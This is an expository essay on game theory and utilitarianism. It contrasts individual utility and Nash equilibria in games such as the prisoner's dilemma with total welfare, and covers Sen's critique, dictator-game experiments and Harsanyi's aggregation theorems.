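# Individual utility in game theory and total welfare in utilitarianism

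## Two meanings of utility, and how a game is written down

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which an agent's best action depends on what other agents will do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and economists, social scientists and biologists have used it since. Utilitarianism, a moral theory about a century and a half older, holds that one should do whatever produces the greatest total welfare. Writers in both fields attach numbers to outcomes and call the numbers "utility". Each player in a game tries to maximize its own utility, while a utilitarian tries to maximize the sum of everyone's. This difference matters wherever several agents affect one another, such as drivers on a road, firms in a market or computer programs whose designers had to choose an objective for them. The word "utility" also has two separate meanings,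 and much confusion comes from switching between them.

### Utility as an amount of welfare

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, used "utility" for the tendency of a thing to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. He treated "benefit", "pleasure" and "happiness" as interchangeable. A warm coat has utility because it tends to make somebody's life more pleasant. Something is in a person's interest when it adds to her total pleasure or reduces her total pain. Bentham thought that the community is a "fictitious body" and that its interest is the sum of its members' interests. He therefore had in mind a quantity that can be added up, both within one person's life and across people.

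Economists took the word "utility" from Bentham in the 1870s. It had meant the usefulness of a thing, such as a coat, but they soon used it to mean the amount of good a person gets. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks they would have done better to leave the word alone, since "good" and "wellbeing" were already available. "Welfare" also means the same thing.

### Utility as a representation of choices

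In the twentieth century economists grew uneasy about defining utility as satisfaction, which nobody could observe. In 1938 Paul Samuelson redefined it in terms of choice, and by the 1950s his approach was standard. In this sense, a utility function represents one agent's preferences by giving one outcome a higher number than another if and only if the agent prefers it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, agents then maximise their utility by definition. This applies to a bee, a firm or a country as well as to a person, because the definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent.

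In *Utility*, the economist David Friedman gives a case in which the two meanings differ. Someone with six months to live would probably be happier not knowing, yet many people would choose to know, because they have projects to finish and things to say to their families. Knowing gives them more utility in the economist's sense, even if it makes them less happy. One could reply that finishing one's projects is itself part of welfare, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Friedman had a friend who spent much of his last few months putting a cluttered house in order for his wife and daughters, and it would be odd to insist that he must have done so for his own good.

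If a utility function only has to rank outcomes by preference, any numbers in the right order will do. For someone who prefers a to b and b to c, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million. Analyzing many games requires more than a ranking, because players face risks, and what a player will risk depends on how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to measure that strength from choices among gambles.

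Suppose a woman would most like to spend a week by the sea, would next like a week in the mountains, and would least like to stay at home. We can assign the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. She then chooses between the mountains for certain and a lottery that sends her to the sea with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home. If p is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and if it is close to 0 she takes the mountains. At some value in between, she does not mind which she gets. If that value is 0.7, the utility of the mountains is 0.7.

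With this number one can work out her other choices. Consider a gamble with a 40% chance of the sea, a 50% chance of the mountains and a 10% chance of home. She regards the mountains as equivalent to a 70% chance of the sea, so the whole gamble is worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75 to her, and she should take it over the mountains for certain. The quantity 0.75 is the gamble's expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices always fit this pattern if its preferences meet four conditions:

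- the agent can rank any two gambles, if only as equally good;
- the rankings do not run in a circle;
- for any outcome between a better and a worse one there is a tipping-point probability like the 0.7 above;
- mixing two gambles in the same proportion with a third does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. We could have given home 20 and the sea 30, which would have put the mountains at 27. An even gamble between sea and home is worse than the mountains on either scale, 0.5 against 0.7 or 25 against 27. In general, if u is a utility function for an agent, so is au + b, for any b and any positive a. The ratios between differences stay the same, so the step from home to the mountains is always 7/3 the size of the step from the mountains to the sea. Other changes do not preserve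 the choices. If we square the original numbers, the mountains drop to 0.49, and an even gamble between sea and home, at 0.5, wrongly appears better.

Kenneth Arrow, whom Broome quotes, saw in 1951 that the theorem gives no reason to think these numbers also measure welfare. One could instead use the squared scale and describe the woman as maximising the expected value of its square root. The usual scale's only advantage is that it describes her behaviour more conveniently. If it also measured welfare, one unit of welfare for certain would have to be exactly as good for a person as an even gamble between two units and none, yet it seems quite plausible that the certain unit is better for her. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed with Arrow, arguing that the numbers show how much importance a person attaches to her various goals and therefore have a proper place in ethics. Broome thinks this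 argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "utility", although he accepts that Harsanyi's own theorems provide a much better one.

The numbers do not show how one person's gain compares with another's. Even if the woman's brother hardly cares where he spends the week, his scale can still run from 0 to 1. Anyone who wants to add their utilities has to deal with this problem.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

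To kick a rock down a hill, you need to know its weight and the slope of the ground, but to kick a person down the hill, you also need to think about what he expects you to do and how he will respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this contrast to identify the situations that call for game theory. A game has players, each with a set of strategies, and a strategy is a plan for what to do in every circumstance that may arise. In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, John Nash attached a definite set of payments to each combination of strategies, one strategy per player. These payments are the payoffs, and a player's payoff is the utility it gets from an outcome. It may reflect anything the player cares about, including how other people fare.

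The most famous game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the police hold two people who committed a robbery together, but only have enough evidence to jail each for two years for stealing the getaway car. They offer each prisoner the same deal. If she confesses and her partner does not, she goes free and her partner gets ten years. If both confess, each gets five years. Only the pattern of the payoffs matters, so we can leave out the story and call staying silent "cooperating" (with the other player) and confessing "defecting". The table gives player 1's payoff first and player 2's second, with their total in brackets.

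| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 5 (total 5) |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 (total 5) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for player 1 in either case, and since the game is symmetric, it is better for player 2 as well. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who each choose what is best for themselves therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

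Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switched to cooperation while the other kept defecting would fall from 1 to 0. In each of the other three cells, at least one player can gain by switching to defection. A cooperator whose partner cooperates can move from 3 to 5, and a cooperator whose partner defects can move from 0 to 1. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that players act independently, without collaborating or communicating, and this assumption might seem to explain why both players get 1 when they could each get 3.

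Letting the players talk beforehand and promise to cooperate doesn't change the outcome, because each does better by defecting whether or not they believe the other's promise. Moving in turn doesn't help either. If player 2 sees player 1 cooperate, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so she defects. If she sees player 1 defect, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects again. Player 1 can foresee this and so defects too. For the players to cooperate, something has to enforce the agreement, or they have to meet repeatedly, since the repeated game has many equilibria in which they cooperate.

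Some games have more than one equilibrium. For example, two players might each get 10 if both choose the first of two options, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. An equilibrium is stable, but it may not be good for any of the players.

### Pareto efficiency and the total

Economists use Pareto efficiency as a cautious test of whether an outcome is wasteful. One outcome is Pareto superior to another if at least one player is better off in it and nobody is worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available outcome is Pareto superior to it. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because both players prefer mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are, including the lopsided ones. Moving from 5, 0 to 3, 3 would help the player who has nothing, but it would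 lower the other player's payoff by 2.

The total is a more demanding standard. Only mutual cooperation meets it, with 6 points against 5, 5 and 2 for the other outcomes. Adding the players' points assumes that a point is worth as much to one player as to the other, which Pareto comparisons do not need to assume. The assumption is easy enough to accept when the points are minutes or coins, but it takes further argument when they are utilities on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.

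The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case of a social dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes an example with many players from Plato. A soldier waits in line for an enemy attack. If the defence will hold, his contribution probably isn't essential, so he would risk his life for nothing by staying. If the line will break, staying is even riskier and just as pointless. Either way, he seems better off running. Every other soldier can reason the same way, so an army of brave men may flee before the enemy has moved, though each would have preferred that all stand and fight. Thomas Hobbes based his case for the state on this kind of problem, arguing that people need somebody with the power to punish those who break their agreements.

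### The utilitarian rule

Write w₁ for the welfare of the first person, w₂ for that of the second, and so on up to the nth. The utilitarian measure of how good an outcome is, is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

and the right act is the one, among those available, whose outcome has the largest W. The formula is short, but it combines several claims that one can accept or reject separately. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, takes the doctrine apart in roughly this way.

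One claim of utilitarianism is that only welfare counts, so a broken promise or an unjust punishment matters only through its effects on how well lives go. The standard objection is that this favours punishing an innocent prisoner if doing so would prevent deadly riots that cause greater harm. Many utilitarians respond by applying the welfare test to general rules instead of single acts, since a society with rules of justice is likely to be happier. Bentham defined welfare as pleasure minus pain, which few modern authors would accept without reservation. Nearly all of them would include the welfare of animals.

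Another claim is that everyone counts equally. Each w enters the sum with the same weight, whether it belongs to a lord or a peasant. Equal shares have no value of their own, however, because the remaining claim is that the sum is the thing to maximise. Suppose one outcome gives two people 3 units of welfare each and another gives them 7 and 0. The totals are 6 and 7, so the utilitarian has to prefer the unequal outcome. Someone could agree that only welfare matters and that everyone counts equally, but still reject maximising the sum. If we take the square root of each person's welfare before adding, so that gains to the badly off weigh more, the equal outcome has the higher total, at about 3.5 against 2.6.

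### What an agent will do and what it should do

Game theory takes the players' aims as given and studies what agents with those aims will do when they interact. Some theorists read it as an account of how a rational agent ought to choose, but they too judge the choice by the agent's own aims. Utilitarianism is a view about which outcomes are better and therefore which acts are right, whether or not anyone is inclined to perform them. A utilitarian can therefore accept that defecting is a player's best strategy in the prisoner's dilemma and still consider it wrong.

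Bentham seems to have believed both that people pursue only their own wellbeing and that the greatest total wellbeing is the proper standard. Broome explains that Bentham could combine the two because he cared less about personal morality than about government, and wanted the law to bring about the greatest total. One difficulty is that lawmakers, on Bentham's psychology, will also pursue only their own wellbeing. We need game theory to work out what self-interested people will do under a proposed law, and a standard such as the utilitarian sum to judge whether the result is better than it would be under another law.

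## Why a player's utility is usually taken to be its own gain

In game theory, a payoff represents how a player ranks an outcome. The ranking can rest on almost any concern, so the formal theory doesn't assume that players are selfish. People often say that it does, and textbooks encourage this mistake by calling players "self-interested". *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, the slides for a game theory course by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, explains that the term means only that each player has its own view of which states of the world it likes, and acts on that view. Such a player need not want to harm others or care only about itself. A nurse who ranks outcomes by how her patients fare is self-interested in this sense.

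Unselfish people can end up in a prisoner's dilemma too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogota. An aid agency will give the most if both saints name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Whatever the other saint does, each gets more food for her own children by naming her own city. So both name their own cities, and both groups of children get less than if each saint had named the other's city.

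Payoffs cannot include every concern about fairness, because they have to obey the conditions for expected utility and some of these concerns do not. *Social preferences and expected utility* (Ismail and Peeters, 2023) gives an example. Alice can choose left, which on average gives her 5 and Bob 10, or right, which on average gives her 15 and Bob 10. If she tosses a fair coin between the two, each of them can expect 10. Suppose she values each option at her own expected money, minus 1 if the two expectations are unequal. Left is then worth 4 to her and right 14, so by the expected-utility rule the coin toss should be worth 9. She values it at 10, because the expectations are equal. She would even prefer the fair coin to one weighted slightly towards right, the option she likes better, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. The conflict disappears if Alice dislikes randomising when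 no one else is involved, and this dislike exactly offsets the effect, but that seems a rather special case.

### Why modellers enter money and time anyway

Most applied models still use the player's own money, time or years in prison as payoffs. CORE Econ's *Social preferences*, part of an introductory textbook, notes that its earlier games assumed self-interest, then shows what changes without that assumption. In its example, a student, Zoë, wins £200 and can share it with her flatmate Yvonne. Zoë keeps it all if she cares only about her own money, but she may give Yvonne £60 if her utility also rises with Yvonne's money.

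To predict the £60, we need to know how much of her own money Zoë would give up for Yvonne to have more. In the textbook's example, if each had £120, Zoë would give up only £4 to get Yvonne another £10. Nobody can observe that rate directly, and it may be different when the money is wages or the flatmate is a stranger. To make the selfish prediction, we need to know only the size of the prize, and a single gift is enough to refute that prediction.

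If we can put whatever we like into the payoffs, we can explain any division after the fact. If Zoë gives nothing, we can say she dislikes Yvonne. If she gives half, she likes equality, and if she gives everything, she enjoys being generous. We can also protect the assumption that people are selfish in this way, by saying that she gave the money away because giving pleased her. The economist Ekkehart Schlicht calls this a misleading game with words. People act out of gratitude, anger and social commitment, and calling all these motives self-serving does not help us predict what anyone will do.

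Own gain is also a tolerable approximation of utility in many markets. Where firms can enter freely, competition drives profits towards zero, so a firm that keeps giving up revenue for others will make losses and eventually close. The economist Ken Binmore extends this reasoning to people whose motives are plainly not selfish. *Ken Binmore* (Andreozzi, 2022) retells his story of a shopkeeper who hands a small boy the candy the boy has paid for. If asked, the shopkeeper would sincerely say that it was the right thing to do. But if he kept both the money and the candy, the boy would tell everyone, and the shopkeeper would lose far more from the damage to his reputation than the candy was worth. Binmore thinks that norms of honesty survive where people don't gain by breaking them, so a model with selfish payoffs can predict which norms will last even though it misdescribes what people are thinking.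 This argument works well for people who deal with one another repeatedly but is much weaker for a one-off gift to a stranger.

### Can anyone cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma?

Binmore also takes the definition of utility in terms of choice further than most. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes his argument. To write down the payoffs for a player called Adam, we ask what he would do if he knew that the other player, Eve, was going to cooperate, and what he would do if he knew she was going to defect. In each case, if he would defect, we give that outcome the higher number. If he would defect in both cases, his choice doesn't depend on what he knows about Eve, so if he is consistent he will defect whatever he guesses about her.

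On this reading, we assign defecting the larger utility because Adam would defect, so the utility can't explain why he does. A player who cooperates is therefore not playing a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the prison sentences are. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, accordingly calls the analysis of the game trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious.

Lehtinen agrees that a modeller should put every motive into the payoffs at the start and not add new ones while analysing the game. He also agrees that players in a true prisoner's dilemma should defect, because defection is better for them whatever the other does. But he argues that payoffs represent players' preferences, and he denies that choices in the game can define those payoffs. Adam does not know what Eve has chosen, so asking what he would do if he knew puts him in a different situation. If such hypothetical choices count,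 we could equally ask whether he would rather have mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and he would pick cooperation. And when we watch people play, we see only the outcome they reach, which doesn't tell us how they rank the others.

Lehtinen seems right about this, but on either view the prisoner's dilemma is harder to apply than it looks. Using it to model an arms race or an overfished lake requires evidence that the parties rank the outcomes in the order that defines the dilemma. A list of profits or prison terms isn't enough, because prisoners who would rather serve extra years than betray each other are playing a different game.

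### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen thought economists had lost something important by treating every choice as a pursuit of one's own interest. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished two ways people depart from self-interest. You act from sympathy when another person's fate affects your own welfare, and from commitment when you choose something you believe is worse for you than another available option. In Sen's example, if the thought of someone being tortured makes you ill and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy. If knowing about the torture leaves you no worse off, but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment.

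Economists can handle sympathy by adding Yvonne's money to Zoë's utility function, so Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, considers sympathy less of a threat to orthodox theory than commitment. Commitment separates what a person chooses from what is good for her. If we define her utility as whatever her choices maximise and also treat it as her own interest, she can never act against her own interest. Sen calls this "definitional egoism" and objects that it makes the definition of rationality arbitrarily narrow.

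Binmore's answer is that commitment belongs in the payoffs like any other motive. *Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae, 2015) describes a prisoner with a commando's training who stays silent to protect his partner, his country and his honour, whatever happens to him. If we give silence the highest payoffs, we predict his behaviour correctly, but the payoffs no longer measure how well his life goes. If his partner confesses, staying silent gets him ten years in prison instead of five, yet the ten years have the higher payoff. This doesn't matter if we only want to predict what he will do, but a utilitarian who added up such payoffs would count five more years in prison as a benefit to him. The same difficulty arises with Friedman's friend, who spent his last months tidying the house for his family. His utility tracks his welfare if he acted from sympathy, but perhaps not if he acted from commitment.

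In another well-known example from Sen, a dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one. If the outcomes are "I eat an apple" and "I don't", no single ranking fits both choices. The defender of payoffs can find a ranking that does by treating taking the last apple and taking one of two as different outcomes. But the modeller then has to know about the guest's manners before writing down the game, and the more such detail we allow, the fewer choices could count as evidence against the theory.

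Amadae argues that game theorists leave no room for commitment, promising, fair play or solidarity as reasons for action. This is largely fair as a description of the usual applications, where the payoffs are money or jail terms, but it is too strong as a claim about the formal theory, since "I broke my promise" can be part of an outcome. Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings. A man may choose according to a ranking that puts his own comfort first and still think it would be better if he chose according to another.

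### Two rankings in one person

In 1955, John Harsanyi drew a related distinction between a person's own preferences and her ethical preferences. Her own preferences guide her everyday choices. They usually favour herself, her family and her friends, though they can include concern for strangers. Her ethical preferences are those she has when she makes herself impartial, which Harsanyi thought might happen only rarely. To find them, she asks which situation she would choose if she had an equal chance of being any of the people in it. A homeowner may oppose new flats that would spoil her view, yet admit she would want them built if she were just as likely to be one of the families who would live there.

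Harsanyi thus gives each person two utility functions, one for the preferences they act on and one for their impartial preferences. Both are ordinary expected-utility functions, whereas Sen doubted that rankings of outcomes were enough. Game theorists need the first function because it predicts how the homeowner will vote. Harsanyi used the second in his argument for utilitarianism. The two could coincide in someone who always acted impartially, and how many people do so is an empirical question.

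### How many people maximise the total?

Economists have studied this with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. In the simplest version, the total is the same however the dictator divides it, so we can't tell from a gift whether she cares about the total. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) avoided this problem by varying the price of giving. It gave 176 students from economics courses eight or eleven problems each. In one, the student divided 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if kept and 2 points to the other person if given away. In others, each token was worth more to the student than to the recipient. Each point was worth ten cents, the recipients were anonymous, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random.

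| What the student maximises | Choice in the 60-token problem | Exact fit | Exact or nearest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | Keep all 60 (60 points and 0) | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| The smaller of the two amounts | Pass 20 (40 points each) | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| The total | Pass all 60 (0 points and 120) | 6.2% | 22.4% |

Only 11 of the 176 students maximised the total in every problem. The last column is more generous, because it assigns each remaining student to whichever pattern her choices came closest to. To see how close, Andreoni and Miller fitted the utility function

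U = (a·sᵖ + (1 − a)·oᵖ)^(1/p)

where s is the student's own money, o is the other person's, and a is the weight on her own. With a = 1 she is selfish. With a = ½ and p = 1 she ranks outcomes by the total, and as p becomes very negative only the smaller amount matters. The students who came near to maximising the total had a = 0.58 and p = 0.67, so they favoured themselves somewhat and also disliked lopsided divisions.

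These results also bear on the worry that payoffs can explain any choice if they include concern for others. If a student's utility depends only on the two amounts of money, some combinations of choices are inconsistent. For instance, if she chose division A when she could have had B, she should not choose B in another problem where A would have left money to spare. Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of these rules, and only three did so by more than a small margin. Someone choosing at random in eight problems would have broken at least one rule 78% of the time. A utility function that includes another person's money can therefore fail a test, as long as we say in advance what goes into it.

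Some students had less friendly preferences. In an extra task, 34 of them faced fixed allocations, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for the other person, and chose how many cents each token would be worth, from 0 to 10. Anyone who cares about her own gain or the total should choose 10. Eight students chose a lower value when the allocation favoured the other person, so they gave up money to make the gap smaller.

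The 6% and 22% are shares of people who maximise total money, whereas a utilitarian maximises total welfare. If a dollar were worth much more to the person with fewer dollars, a utilitarian would divide the tokens more evenly. That can hardly matter when students are dividing a few dollars. A utilitarian might also keep everything to give to someone poorer outside the room, and she would then be classified as selfish.

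Other experiments suggest that the total matters to more people than the strict figure implies, though usually alongside other concerns. In simple games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin reported in 2002, about half the choosers gave up 25 of their 400 units to raise another person's amount from 400 to 750. Their subjects generally cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than about reducing differences. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) had subjects choose between divisions among three people, and could explain most choices by a mixture of own gain, the total and the smallest share. But their subjects studied economics and business, and Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt replied in 2006 that people from other fields care much less about the total. This also casts some doubt on Andreoni and Miller's figures, since all their subjects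 came from economics courses.

Generosity also depends on the setting. When a token was worth the same to both people, Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23% on average. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred papers found that dictators gave an average of about 28%, and about 36% of them gave nothing. In two experiments where not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, the averages were only 9% and 15%. In *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich and colleagues ran games in fifteen small-scale societies and found that behavior varied much more between groups than earlier researchers had found. People were more cooperative and generous where they traded more in markets and where they benefited more from cooperating in everyday life.

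Binmore replied in *Economic man* that these findings broadly support the way game theorists already think about social norms, and that many other experiments favour the selfish model. He believes that apparent concern for others is often a habit people have not yet unlearned. Andreozzi illustrates this with a game in which a proposer offers to split four euros either evenly or three to one in her favour. If the responder rejects the uneven offer, both get nothing. If 90% of proposers make fair offers and 90% of responders reject unfair ones, a proposer who switches to the unfair offer gets three euros a tenth of the time, or 30 cents on average instead of 2 euros. A responder who starts accepting unfair offers gains one euro a tenth of the time, or 10 cents on average. Proposers therefore have a strong reason to stay fair, while responders have little reason to change, so fairness can last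 among people who only learn which choices earn them more.

Dictators cannot face rejection, so this doesn't explain their gifts unless they bring habits from outside the laboratory. There is some evidence that experience matters. In games where people contribute to a common fund, they gave less in the last round than in the first. But in an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Miller, subjects who played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned partners still cooperated 20% of the time on average. That is within the 6% to 22% that the preferences from the dictator game would predict.

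## What it takes to add utilities into a collective objective

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section and multiply all of player 2's payoffs by 10.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 30 (total 33) | 0, 50 (total 50) |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 (total 5) | 1, 10 (total 11) |

The game is strategically the same as before. Player 2 still does better by defecting, getting 50 instead of 30 if player 1 cooperates and 10 instead of 0 if player 1 defects. Mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium, and the other three outcomes are still Pareto efficient. But the largest total now comes from player 1 cooperating and player 2 defecting, instead of from mutual cooperation. A utilitarian who treated these numbers as amounts of welfare would therefore want player 2 to exploit player 1.

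We can find an equilibrium by comparing each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, but to find the largest total, we have to decide whether player 2's gain from exploiting a cooperator outweighs player 1's loss. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. We don't need to know who is better off overall, because adding 100 to each of player 2's payoffs raises every total by 100 and leaves the best outcome the same.

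A rough comparison of the two players' utilities is enough to find the largest total in this game. If each unit of player 2's original payoffs counts as k units of player 1's, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3k, mutual defection 1 + k, and the two lopsided outcomes 5k and 5. Mutual cooperation has the largest total if k is between 2/3 and 3/2. Above that range, the total is largest when player 2 exploits player 1, and below it, when player 1 exploits player 2. Mutual defection is never best, so without any comparison the sum can rule out only that outcome, which the Pareto test already rules out.

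Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, compares adding raw utilities to judging which of two rooms is warmer when their thermometers may use different scales. Many economists, following Lionel Robbins, went further, concluding that interpersonal comparisons are meaningless. Harsanyi replied that we make them all the time. Someone who can't use an expensive opera ticket can usually decide which of two friends would enjoy it more. But another person might pick the other friend, and the friends' own choices wouldn't show which giver was right.

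### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Even if we can compare people's gains, it isn't obvious that we should add them. We could multiply them, or look only at whoever has least. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 gives a reason for it. The theorem concerns an observer who ranks outcomes and gambles for a whole group, and it has three premises:

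- each individual's ranking of gambles meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions;
- the observer's ranking meets them too;
- if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, the observer ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, she ranks it higher.

The last premise is a Pareto principle, applied before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out. From these premises it follows that the observer ranks outcomes by

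W = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function of person i and each kᵢ is a positive weight. She ranks gambles by the expected value of W.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example of dividing fruit between two people to show where the adding comes from. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can give a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0 on each of their scales. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. On the observer's scale, let giving both people bananas have value 1 and giving both coconuts have value 0. We want to know how good it is to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

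Consider two ways of using a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither of them has a reason to prefer one arrangement to the other, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good. The observer values a gamble at its expected utility, so if V stands for her utility, with Ann's fruit written first,

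½V(apple, strawberry) + ½V(coconut, coconut) = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry)

Coconuts for both are worth 0, so V(apple, strawberry) is the sum of V(apple, coconut) and V(coconut, strawberry). Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut in either case, so by the Pareto principle V(apple, coconut) is 0.6 times V(banana, coconut). Similarly, V(coconut, strawberry) is 0.5 times V(coconut, banana). If we call V(banana, coconut) Ann's weight and V(coconut, banana) Bob's weight, then V(apple, strawberry) is 0.6 times Ann's weight plus 0.5 times Bob's. The proof doesn't determine the weights.

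The proof assumes that the observer ranks gambles by expected utility, and the economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate his point with a mother who has one present and two children. She thinks it equally good for either child to get the present, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them, because the toss gives both a fair chance. An expected-utility maximiser can't prefer the toss, since it leads to one of two outcomes that she ranks equally. Harsanyi answered that the children have already been through "the great lottery of life", which decided who each of them would be. This seems a poor answer, since it would make every fair draw pointless. A utilitarian could say instead that a child who loses a fair toss feels less hurt than one her mother passes over, so the outcomes aren't the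 same. But the mother might prefer the toss even if the children never found out how she had chosen.

### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Harsanyi's other argument, the impartial observer theorem, builds on his idea that we judge impartially when we choose as if we had an equal chance of being anyone. The observer again meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. When she imagines being Ann, she takes on Ann's tastes as well as her circumstances, so she ranks prospects for Ann as Ann does. And one outcome is better than another if she would prefer it while having an equal chance of being each of the n people in it. She then ranks outcomes by

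W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n

where Uᵢ is the observer's utility for being person i. This is just her expected utility when each identity has probability 1/n. Because she adopts Ann's ranking whenever she imagines being Ann, U for Ann is Ann's own utility function, except perhaps for its zero and unit. To fix the unit, she has to say how being Ann with a banana compares with being Bob with a banana, and how being Ann with a coconut compares with being Bob with one. She has to make the interpersonal comparisons herself.

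Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can fully adopt another person's preferences. Alice may be able to imagine having some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's preferences, but presumably not all of them. If she has to set aside all her own preferences, it is unclear who is doing the judging. In 1971, John Rawls similarly imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", but he did not let them use probabilities or the expected-utility rule. He thought they would make the worst position in society as good as possible. So not knowing who one will be leads to adding utilities only if one also accepts the expected-utility rule.

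The 1/n in the formula gives everyone equal weight, but equal weights mean nothing until we put everyone's utilities on a common scale, and neither theorem provides one. We could multiply Bob's utility function by 10 and divide his weight by 10, and the ranking of outcomes would be the same. In 1955 Harsanyi accepted that each observer would bring her own weights. He later proposed choosing the individual utility functions so that the weights come out equal. This is always possible, but Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the aggregation theorem justifies this choice. Two observers, or two machines that both serve everyone, can meet all of the theorem's premises and still disagree about what is best.

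One could add a premise of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that everyone then has the same utility function of welfare, which makes the weights equal. But to apply this premise, we have to know when Bob's welfare in one outcome equals Ann's in another, and we need some other way to make that interpersonal comparison.

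### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Even once the weights are settled, the aggregation theorem only supports adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas a utilitarian wants to add welfare. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had never shown these to be the same, and the economist John Weymark later formalized the objection. Arrow raised a similar doubt in 1951, but here the case for utilitarianism depends on whether the two are the same.

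Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the point with the square roots of welfare from the first section. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, an observer who adds utilities prefers giving two people 5 units of welfare each to giving one person 10 and the other none, though total welfare is the same. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, because it gives priority to people who are worse off.

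The abstract of *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) describes the objection that expected utility theory is ordinal, while utilitarianism needs cardinal utility. An ordinal theory only ranks options, while a cardinal one also measures how large the differences between them are. We could cube the expected utility of every gamble without changing anyone's ranking. If we used these cubes as people's utilities, the observer would rank gambles by adding the cube roots of those utilities rather than the utilities themselves.

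Utility can rise in proportion to welfare only if people have no reason to be cautious with their own welfare, which Broome finds implausible at first sight. If they do have reason to be cautious, the theorem supports prioritarianism, because it requires the observer to be as averse to inequality between people as those people are to risk in their own lives.

A utilitarian who allows people to be cautious can violate the Pareto principle. Suppose that utility is again the square root of welfare, and that Ann and Bob can either have 5 units of welfare each or toss a coin for 11 units, with nothing for the loser. They both prefer the 5 units, which have a utility of about 2.2, to the coin toss, which has an expected utility of about 1.7. But total welfare is 11 if they toss the coin, however it lands, and only 10 if they don't. To maximise the total, the utilitarian has to choose the coin toss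 against both their preferences.

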